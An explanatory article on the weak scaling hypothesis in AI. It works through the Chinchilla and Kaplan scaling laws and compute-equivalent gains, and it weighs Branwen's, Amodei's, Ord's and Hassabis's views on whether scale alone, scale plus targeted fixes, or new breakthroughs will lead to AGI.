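# The weak scaling hypothesis in artificial intelligence

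## How performance grows with compute, data and model size

The weak scaling hypothesis is one of three positions on what it will take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The strong scaling hypothesis is that scaling up existing architectures and training methods is enough. The weak scaling hypothesis is that scale remains the main driver of progress, but specific bottlenecks need targeted, incremental changes to the architecture or the training algorithm. The breakthrough view is that AGI needs at least one fundamentally new idea.

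Scale means the training compute, parameters and data that developers put into a model. *Scaling*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, points out that supporters and critics of scaling agree that more of these makes a language model better. Researchers have also measured how much better, and any of the three positions has to fit those measurements.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

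A language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in that study) a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it.

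The architecture is the fixed plan of operations that turns the tokens so far into a prediction. Today's language models descend from the Transformer, a 2017 architecture whose central operation, attention, gives the model direct access to every earlier token in its input. The older LSTM instead reads tokens one at a time and carries a running summary forward. The training algorithm is the procedure that sets the model's parameters. It measures the model's prediction error on a batch of text, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce that error, moves them all a small step, and repeats. Engineers can change either the architecture or the training algorithm independently, but "algorithmic progress" in this literature usually includes changes to both.

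Loss measures a model's prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.94 is about what a model would get if it always treated seven tokens, including the correct one, as equally likely.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute by counting these operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. The estimate leaves out some of the operations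 used for attention, which matter little unless the input is very long for the model's size.

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, on a very large body of text, often takes the most compute. It produces what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a base model, which has broad knowledge and general capabilities. Post-training is further training on selected examples and feedback to make the model better at the tasks people want from it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also use the term for techniques that let a model use more computing power while it answers. They report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, though more pretraining compute still helps. In the formulas below, C is pretraining compute only.

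### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, parameters and data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 Transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted their final losses with

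L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens;
- E is the floor, the unpredictability of text itself, which no model could remove (fitted value 1.69);
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters (A = 406.4, α = 0.34);
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text (B = 410.7, β = 0.28).

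A and B set the scale of the two extra losses, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast each loss shrinks as its resource grows. With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the model-size term and leaves the data term unchanged. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) interprets the three terms in the same way: one part of the loss is what no learner can remove, a second comes from the model's limited size, and a third comes from limited training text.

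Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, to test their result. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, very roughly a trillion words, so its compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The model-size term in the law is 406.4 / (70 billion)⁰·³⁴, or about 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083. The data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)⁰·²⁸, or about 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163. Adding both to the constant 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

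If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of √10, about 3.2. The model-size term falls to 0.056, the data term to 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. The table also shows a hundredfold increase and, for comparison, Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with about the same compute as Chinchilla. All the losses are calculated from the formula.

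| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 × Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 × Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

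Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07, and halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this slow improvement as the reason why dividing a compute budget well matters so much.

The constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Refitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and rounding β to 0.28 for publication had increased the error. With the new constants, unrounded, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, and ten times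 the compute lowers it to about 1.92.

The two versions give similar total losses but divide them differently between the floor and the part that scale can remove. The first leaves 0.25 of Chinchilla's loss for scale to remove, and the second leaves only 0.16. A better curve fit thus reduced the estimated distance to the floor by about a third, and arguments based on that distance, in either direction, should take this into account.

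### How to divide a budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) strongly favored the large model. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and the data not quite twice as large. Much of the field followed this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

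Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the training algorithm take smaller steps towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models and treated the loss partway through a long run as the loss of a shorter run. But a run stopped partway has not yet taken the small final steps, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there. Training on less data therefore seemed less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The earlier models were also smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

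The test was Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its training data and the same compute budget. It did better than Gopher on nearly every evaluation. As the table shows, the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla because Gopher's model-size term was already small and most of its avoidable loss came from too little training data.

The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up in replication. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20, whereas the 2022 constants imply some 70, which conflicts with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla and with the two other methods in their study. Other groups have also found that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. Developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. As *Agentic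 Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model for much longer.

### Loss is not ability, and the recipe is fixed

The scaling law predicts a model's average error on the next token. It does not directly predict the abilities people care about, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program. In the Chinchilla test, lower error mostly came with better abilities. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Yet Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the scaling law offered no way to predict which subjects those would be.

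A large change in what a model has learned can also produce only a small change in loss. The writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Suppose one model guesses at random between "he" and "she", and another always gets the pronoun right. Any reader would notice the difference, but Branwen estimates that it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, because pronouns that depend on such knowledge are a tiny share of all characters. He takes this as a reason to expect a lot from the last small reductions in loss. He also describes the opposite worry, that a model might use its extra capacity to learn more and more surface facts and never learn to reason. The scaling laws do not predict what abilities the next large drop in loss would bring, and Branwen wrote that he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

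The other limit matters more for the dispute between the strong and the weak hypothesis. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that researchers estimate these curves within controlled families of models, keeping the architecture and training method fixed while changing the scale. Within one family, many design choices hardly matter. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide Transformer with 6 layers and a narrower one with 48 had losses within 3% of each other. Differences between families matter more. Their LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but did worse on later tokens, where good predictions depend on more of the preceding text.

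A fitted law therefore describes one training recipe, and A, B, α and β may all change under another. Hoffmann and colleagues say that future models and training methods should be designed to raise the exponents. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in the form of the equation, the training setup and the curve fitting can also lead to significantly different conclusions. The Chinchilla fit comes from runs that used almost all of their text only once, so it provides little evidence about training on the same text many times.

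### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing scale with better methods requires a common unit, and compute is a better one than loss. The loss curve is so flat that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. For example, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating part of the training data raised loss by 2 to 4%. A run without repetition would have reached the same loss with 19 to 33% less compute.

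Improvements are usually measured by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which they cut the compute needed to reach the same performance. Using the scaling-law constants published in 2022, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with a bit less than a third of Gopher's compute, a gain of about 3.4. With the re-estimated constants, the gain is about 2. Both figures are rough, and the gap between them shows how much such estimates depend on the fitted curve.

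The unit also works for test scores. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining. For each technique, the paper estimates how much training compute a model without it would need to match the score of a model with it, then divides that by the compute actually used. Most of the techniques scored above 5, and some above 20. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is not equivalent to five times the compute, because more pretraining tends to help on nearly all tasks, while a technique may help on only some. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, may improve its arithmetic as much as a large increase in training compute would, but do nothing for its translation.

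The factor may also depend on the compute budget, and may be larger for a big training run than for a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one needs C/f(C) to match it.

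## The case that scaling existing methods is enough

Compute-equivalent gain expresses a better method as a saving in compute, and supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis see better methods in much the same way. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen defined their position as the claim that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. Researchers can apply such an architecture, of which attention is an example, fairly uniformly to many kinds of data. On this view, a powerful network is a weak one scaled up, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

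The definition allows for one discovery, the architecture itself. Branwen, writing in 2020 just after GPT-3 appeared, thought researchers had already found it.

### From prediction to understanding

Branwen's main argument is about what a model has to learn to predict text. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and what other people know and want. A model learns the easy regularities first, because they reduce the loss fastest. Branwen describes this order in bits per character, an average like the loss described earlier, except that it uses base-2 logarithms and counts characters instead of tokens. His numbers are illustrative and come from watching small recurrent networks train.

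- A model that guesses blindly has a loss of 8 bits per character. Once it has learned how often each letter and the space occur, the loss is around 5.
- Vocabulary, spelling and punctuation bring it down to 3 or 4.
- Associations between words, such as "Washington" turning up near "Jefferson", bring it a little below 3.
- At about 2 bits the model has begun to use word order, and its sentences start to make sense.
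- Between 1 and 2 bits, its text can pass for human writing for a few sentences, until a character who was alive turns out to be dead.
- People who guess the next character themselves get to about 0.7.

By the end of training, a model no longer makes the easy errors. It still makes errors such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or losing track of a dozen dinner guests scheming against one another. Branwen argues that a model has to represent causes, logic and other minds to remove these errors. If it predicted text as well as a person could, he sees no grounds for denying that it understood the text.

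At first, a model memorizes examples instead of learning general rules. For addition, a table of tens of thousands of sums is easier to learn than a general procedure and may take up no more of the network. But web text contains far too many sums for a table to hold. With enough data and training, Branwen expects the general procedure to become the more efficient way to reduce the loss.

The weak point in Branwen's argument is its last step, which assumes a model that predicts every passage as well as a person does. A loss of 0.7 is an average, so a model could reach it by beating people on names, dates and stock phrases while still doing worse than them wherever prediction requires reasoning.

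Branwen called the argument logically impeccable but had never found it convincing, because computer science has other methods that solve every problem in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. Learning by prediction might have been another such method. It might have required more text than exists, or models many orders of magnitude too large to build. The architecture might also have been unable to learn abstraction, so that performance leveled off early.

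Branwen replied by pointing to GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and whose loss still fell along the predicted curve. That is good evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't show how much more scaling is needed to match a person. In a footnote, Branwen made a guess that he called irresponsible. If a person's loss is half of GPT-3's and the curve continues, matching a person would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would have cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices.

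The form of the curve also matters. Branwen used a formula with no floor on loss. With its 2022 constants, the Chinchilla law gives GPT-3 a loss of about 2.0 and has a floor of 1.69, so no amount of scale would halve GPT-3's loss. If that floor is the unpredictability of text, no person could get below it either. The comparison is loose because the two formulas were fitted to different text, but it suggests that either people are less far ahead of GPT-3 at prediction than Branwen assumed or the fitted floor is too high.

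### Abilities that nobody planned

GPT-3 also gave Branwen his best evidence that scale brings more than a lower loss. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but when users put a few examples of an unfamiliar task in the prompt, the model would often do the task without further training. Nobody had built that ability in, and Branwen knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of when it would appear.

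Researchers have since argued about whether such abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which smaller models scored close to chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. For example, if a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time, independently, scores 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%, so steady improvement on each token produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the improvement looked gradual.

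The objection that skills grow gradually does not dispute that models gain abilities nobody planned, but it matters for forecasting. If the growth is gradual, developers can predict an ability from earlier progress, which fits the strong hypothesis well. If skills jump, a failure by today's largest model is poor evidence about whether the next one will fail. In either case, someone who needs the whole answer to a sum to be right will see a sudden improvement.

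Scale has produced important abilities that nobody sought, but it has been slower to produce some that its supporters expected. In 2022 Branwen published a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and he added comments in 2025. He had predicted that the largest vision models would stop falling for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them. He later commented that this remains unproven and that researchers dropped the line of work. He had also predicted that continual learning, the ability to go on learning after the initial training, would come naturally to models trained on a steady stream of new data. He still thinks scaling research supports this, but notes that developers do not yet use it.

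### Architecture as a saving

On the strong view, the choice of architecture affects how much it costs to build intelligence much more than whether it can be built. Branwen thought that recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, "probably would've worked" in place of Transformers. Large recurrent networks cost much more to train, and engineers find it harder to spread the training over many machines. Some papers show that Transformers are mathematically close to older designs, and Branwen took this as a hint that the main advantage of Transformers is how well they suit current hardware.

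In 2022 he went further and suggested that developers might drop attention altogether, because the differences between architectures stop mattering at scale. In hindsight, he also considered automated searches for better architectures a waste of compute compared with scaling up a standard model. Developers have not dropped attention so far. In 2025 he commented that networks without it do surprisingly well in research but remain distinctly inferior, and that developers do not use them in practice.

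The strong and weak hypotheses are closer here than their names suggest. Someone who holds the weak one can agree that recurrent networks would have worked with enough compute, but that nobody could have paid for it. A bottleneck is a limit that scale alone does not remove at a feasible price, so a method that saves enough compute removes one. The two positions differ on how large such savings are and whether they grow with scale. The LSTMs' weakness on later tokens in the tests by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that they might grow.

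### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, described a similar view in a 2017 essay, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote as a researcher at OpenAI and circulated among his colleagues. Kevin Roose published the first ten of its more than 25 pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* (2026).

Amodei compared training a network to making a snowflake. The only way to make one is to set up the right conditions in a chamber and wait, because nobody can assemble it from splinters of ice. The laws of physics stand for the training target, the raw material stands for compute, and the size of the chamber stands for the number of parameters. Temperature, pressure and humidity stand for normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. The waiting time stands for the amount of experience the network gets.

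Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the idea famous in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation had repeatedly overtaken methods built on researchers' knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. The essay does not single out Transformers or next-token prediction as the methods to scale.

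Amodei restated his hypothesis in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled listing seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to normalization and numerical stability. He said that clever new techniques do not matter very much. He also told the Financial Times that the big blob of compute still had a long way to go, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* (2026).

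Only three of the seven items are plain quantities. Of the seven, the objective has changed most in practice. Amodei now counts two kinds of objective, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. For some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer automatically; for others, the reward depends on judgment. He reports that scores on a wide variety of tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, so he counts that compute as part of "scale". Patel pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

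Amodei's hypothesis is as strong as Branwen's on architecture, because his list includes no particular design, but it is looser on training. He did not add the extra items later, since the snowflake passage already includes a training target and normalization. Reinforcement learning was also an existing method in 2017. Scaling up GPT-3's recipe might have seemed enough in 2020, but developers have since added a second large training stage with a different objective. If every new objective counts as an example of item five, almost any change to training fits the hypothesis, which makes it hard to tell from the weak one.

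The hypothesis still rules out the need for a different way of learning, and Patel pressed Amodei on this point. He paraphrased Sutton's objection to language models, which is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees, but said the difference probably does not matter. People start with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts from random numbers, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and individual learning. He said the practice environments are meant to produce general skill, as varied web text did for GPT-2. GPT-1 had trained on a narrow set of fiction and generalized poorly.

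He was less definite about learning on the job. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading, and learn from them while it works. He thought this, together with broad training, "may just be enough" for AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", but said there might be gaps. Anthropic is also working on continual learning directly. The simplest idea he mentioned is a longer input, which he regards as an engineering problem. A developer who was certain of the strong hypothesis would have little reason to hedge by working on continual learning, though a company might also do so because it would make a better product sooner.

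### Poor returns on compute

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has worked but objects to how much compute it takes. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls roughly as C^−0.05, so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 shows accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a straight line, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the training or test-time compute. Amodei cites the same kind of line as support for his hypothesis, while Ord takes it to mean that steady gains require exponentially more compute, which in computer science is usually a sign of brute force. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor each year but don't change the curve's steepness.

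Ord himself provides much of the reply to his objection. When researchers found the scaling laws, the largest training runs were still so cheap that companies could afford to make them thousands of times larger. Small gains in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money, and a good enough system might help find more efficient methods. His objection is therefore about whether scaling is affordable, and it leaves open whether scaling would eventually work.

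Branwen's guess of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 35,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as the research institute Epoch AI has estimated, developers would reach that level about seven and a half years after GPT-4's release, in late 2030. This date assumes that an admittedly irresponsible extrapolation is right and that someone keeps paying for the growth in compute.

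Investors and customers have so far paid for scaling. Campbell Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, says that Anthropic's revenue is growing tenfold a year while AI companies' compute grows threefold. This fits Ord's point that income can rise much faster than accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because better training methods and products also contributed to the revenue.

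Amodei is careful about how much compute to buy. According to Fortune (2026), he says that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He told Patel that Anthropic would go bankrupt if, for example, it committed to $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, and its revenue was then only $800 billion.

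## The case for scale plus targeted changes

A company with a limited compute budget may gain as much from a cheap way around an obstacle as from a larger budget. The weak scaling hypothesis builds on this idea, but writers have also used the name for two other ideas, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Three meanings of "weak"

Branwen introduced the term in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when he asked why DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had not built GPT-3 despite having the money, hardware and people. He answered that DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis", on which researchers have to "find the right algorithms" for AGI by rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module. They would invent and tune an algorithm for each job every animal has to do, such as exploring, remembering, learning how the world works and connecting rewards with its own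 actions, and then combine the algorithms at the end. On this view, people have no special ingredient that rats lack, so a laboratory could build an artificial rat first and scale up its modules to reach human level. Rats are also much easier to experiment on.

In this plan, compute would run the modules, which would be huge by the standards of 2020, and would serve as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". Branwen's example was Agent57, a DeepMind program for Atari games that combined many separate techniques. He guessed that the project would take another decade or two. OpenAI was instead betting on simple learning algorithms and large, simple networks.

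Branwen was describing DeepMind as an outsider who thought it was making a mistake, so his account is weak evidence of what its researchers believed. He attributed the view particularly to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and then chief executive, but was unsure whether Shane Legg, another co-founder, held it.

The AI Safety Atlas credits Branwen with the term, but *Scaling* defines it differently, with scale as the main driver and only incremental help needed. This nearly reverses the roles of compute and ideas. In the plan Branwen described, researchers still had to discover the main algorithms, and compute helped them search. In the textbook version, they already have a general method that works, and new ideas remove the obstacles to scaling it.

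In 2020, someone who held the DeepMind view had little reason to build GPT-3, since a text predictor would be one module at most, whereas someone who held the textbook view would have built it, looked for whatever was limiting it, and changed that.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak scaling hypothesis" in a third way, to mean that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute. They report exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 for tasks such as vision, speech and language, so halving the error takes about 7 to 20,000 times as much compute. Their strong hypothesis, which they consider untestable as it stands, adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls.

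People on every side of the dispute about AGI can accept this weak hypothesis, because a model's error can keep falling whether or not the model matches a person. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong hypothesis also builds on their weak one. The textbook's two hypotheses contradict each other, because existing methods either are enough or need changes. A smooth loss curve therefore supports the weak hypothesis in the third sense but doesn't show which of the textbook's two is correct.

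### Three claims that can fail separately

The textbook version combines three claims, and each could be false while the other two are true.

| Claim | Strong scaling hypothesis | Breakthrough view |
|---|---|---|
| Scale is the main driver of progress | Accepts it | Supporters disagree |
| Some bottlenecks will not yield to scale at a feasible cost | Denies it | Accepts it |
| Incremental changes will remove those bottlenecks | Has no need of it | Denies it |

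The first claim would fail if better methods accounted for most progress. Researchers might still reach AGI through a long series of small inventions, with compute mattering less. As Branwen described it, DeepMind's plan was close to this, with little risk or surprise until the final assembly. Among people who expect a breakthrough, some think scaled-up language models will be a large part of the final system, and others think they are a dead end.

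The strong hypothesis denies the second claim, but only for current methods. Its supporters can grant that recurrent networks would have cost too much and that the Transformer solved the problem. Once developers adopt a change, it becomes one of the "existing methods" available to scale. The weak hypothesis could therefore have been right in 2017 and the strong one right today, so the bottlenecks that researchers have already removed don't show that any remain.

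The third claim is the easiest to refute in principle, because a single bottleneck that needs a fundamentally new idea would be enough, even if small changes solved all the others. The weak hypothesis requires at least one obstacle that scale cannot affordably remove, and a modest solution to every such obstacle on the way to AGI. It is therefore a less safe compromise between the other two positions than it may look.

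### How much the textbook's arguments support

The main argument in *Scaling* is based on how much past progress came from better algorithms. Citing Ho and colleagues (2024), the chapter attributes 35% of progress in language models to algorithms and 65% to scale. It uses these figures to support both hypotheses, and acknowledges doing so. It argues for the strong one on the grounds that scale matters far more than algorithms, and for the weak one on the grounds that 35% is too much to ignore. Both readings are fair, but the split is relevant only to the first claim, which the two hypotheses share.

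Evidence that better algorithms helped also doesn't show that they were necessary. Suppose the split refers to orders of magnitude, with 65% of the gain coming from growth in actual compute and 35% from better methods. While compute grew a hundredfold, better methods would have reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 12. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a developer without those methods would have been less than two years behind.

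Over a period when compute grew a millionfold, the same split implies that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1,700. A training run that cost $100 million would have cost $170 billion with the old methods, which almost no company could pay. The share from better methods is 35% in both cases, but they look necessary only in the second. Even then, the savings might come from hundreds of small efficiency improvements, whereas the weak hypothesis is about specific bottlenecks.

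The chapter also takes the Chinchilla result to mean that many models were badly balanced, so better scaling strategies can still bring gains without a breakthrough. But Hoffmann and colleagues kept the Transformer and next-token prediction and changed only how they divided compute between model size and training data, which a supporter of the strong hypothesis can call scaling done properly. Developers also get this gain only once, when they switch to the best ratio.

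Chinchilla corrected a mistake that would have wasted a larger share of compute at greater scale. Someone therefore had to find and fix it, which strengthens the case for the weak hypothesis. Suppose DeepMind had spent a hundred times Gopher's compute and divided the increase as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. By the 2022 constants, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would have reached the same loss with about 17 times less compute, compared with 3.4 times less for Gopher itself. With the re-estimated constants, the saving grows from a factor of about 2 at Gopher's scale to between 6 and 7 at a hundred times its compute.

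The remaining argument is about hardware. A chip can multiply two 8-bit numbers faster than two 32-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers also take up less memory. Neural networks tolerate the rounding fairly well. *Scaling* cites order-of-magnitude improvements in performance from chips that support such low-precision arithmetic, and counts them as targeted improvements. These chips perform more operations per second, but they do not reduce the number of operations a model needs. In the Chinchilla law, C goes up and the constants stay the same. Engineers may have to adjust the training algorithm to cope with the rounding, and that would be a targeted change. But the gain comes from cheaper compute, which is one reason scaling has been affordable, and it fits the strong hypothesis as well as the weak one.

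So the textbook's case for the weak hypothesis gives little support to the second claim, which separates it from the strong hypothesis. The chapter's better evidence for that claim is in its case against the strong hypothesis, where it cites a forecast that developers will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Extra parameters do not reduce the data term in the Chinchilla law, so a developer who runs out of text gets less and less from a larger model. The chapter mentions video and synthetic data, which models generate, as possible other sources of training data, but says it is unclear whether a model can learn as much from synthetic data as from human writing.

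Branwen's essay supports the strong hypothesis, but it contains another good example. GPT-3 could take in only a fairly short passage at a time. Branwen thought this severely limited the model and made more efficient attention necessary. Adding parameters doesn't let a model use a page that doesn't fit into its input, so someone has to remove this limit by changing the design or using more compute to process longer inputs.

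He also blamed some of GPT-3's poor arithmetic on how its text was split into tokens, and noted that writing numbers with commas markedly improved its five-digit addition. This is a weaker example of a bottleneck, because a larger model might have learned to add anyway, and the commas may only have been an easy substitute for scale.

*Scaling* also considers whether both hypotheses miss much of what matters. Both are about a single model, but developers can also connect a model to tools, let it look things up, or have several models work together. The chapter compares a single model to a transistor, which does little alone but can form a supercomputer when combined with enough others. Giving a calculator to a model that multiplies badly removes the bottleneck without enlarging the model or changing its architecture or training. Such fixes are incremental and require few resources, so they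 fit the spirit of the weak hypothesis, but the textbook's definition does not cover them.

### Research plans that fit a different definition

The chapter also lists two research plans from 2022, Yann LeCun's H-JEPA architecture and Rich Sutton's Alberta Plan, that "might" support the weak hypothesis. Neither fits the textbook's definition of the hypothesis well, because both would replace the basis of today's language models instead of keeping it and repairing particular parts. LeCun wants a system that predicts abstract descriptions of the world instead of tokens, and Sutton wants agents that learn continually from their own experience.

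The list makes more sense under Branwen's original meaning, at least for LeCun, who proposed a set of separate modules that researchers would have to develop and then combine. Sutton is harder to classify because he wants to scale general methods but doesn't think language models are the right ones. If researchers need LeCun's or Sutton's plan to reach AGI, that would be evidence for the breakthrough view.

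The chapter's list of supporters of the strong hypothesis has a similar problem. The list includes DeepMind's safety team, which the chapter quotes as writing in 2022 that there are "not many more fundamental innovations needed for AGI". Taken literally, "not many more" allows for a few, while both the strong and the weak hypothesis rule out even one.

### Where Demis Hassabis stands

Hassabis has described his position several times since Branwen attributed the weak hypothesis to him. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an interview summary, reports that DeepMind moved resources to scaling when it began to show results, and that Hassabis said a true scientist can't be too dogmatic about an idea. This suggests that DeepMind has abandoned the plan Branwen described, or at least no longer relies on it. The summary also says Hassabis expects AGI to take "one or two more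 transformer-level breakthroughs" in addition to scaling.

Demis Hassabis gave the fullest statement of this position in January 2026, in a conversation at Davos with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published it as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Hassabis said that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", which he expected in continual learning, better memory, longer or more efficient use of the input, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He left open whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but said that if pushed he would probably say no.

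Hassabis was close to the weak hypothesis on the importance of scale. He saw plenty of room to improve existing techniques. He was sure that foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, would be a key component of AGI, and he thought they might be the only one. He rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He said on the 20VC podcast that scaling still brought results, "although they're a bit less than they were at the start", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

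The clearest sign of Hassabis's position is his passing remark to Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". He counts many small improvements as part of scaling, but not entirely new ideas for architectures. If scaling in this broad sense isn't enough, neither is scale plus incremental changes. As he uses the terms, then, Hassabis leans towards the breakthrough view, though he expects only one or two breakthroughs and isn't certain that AGI needs any.

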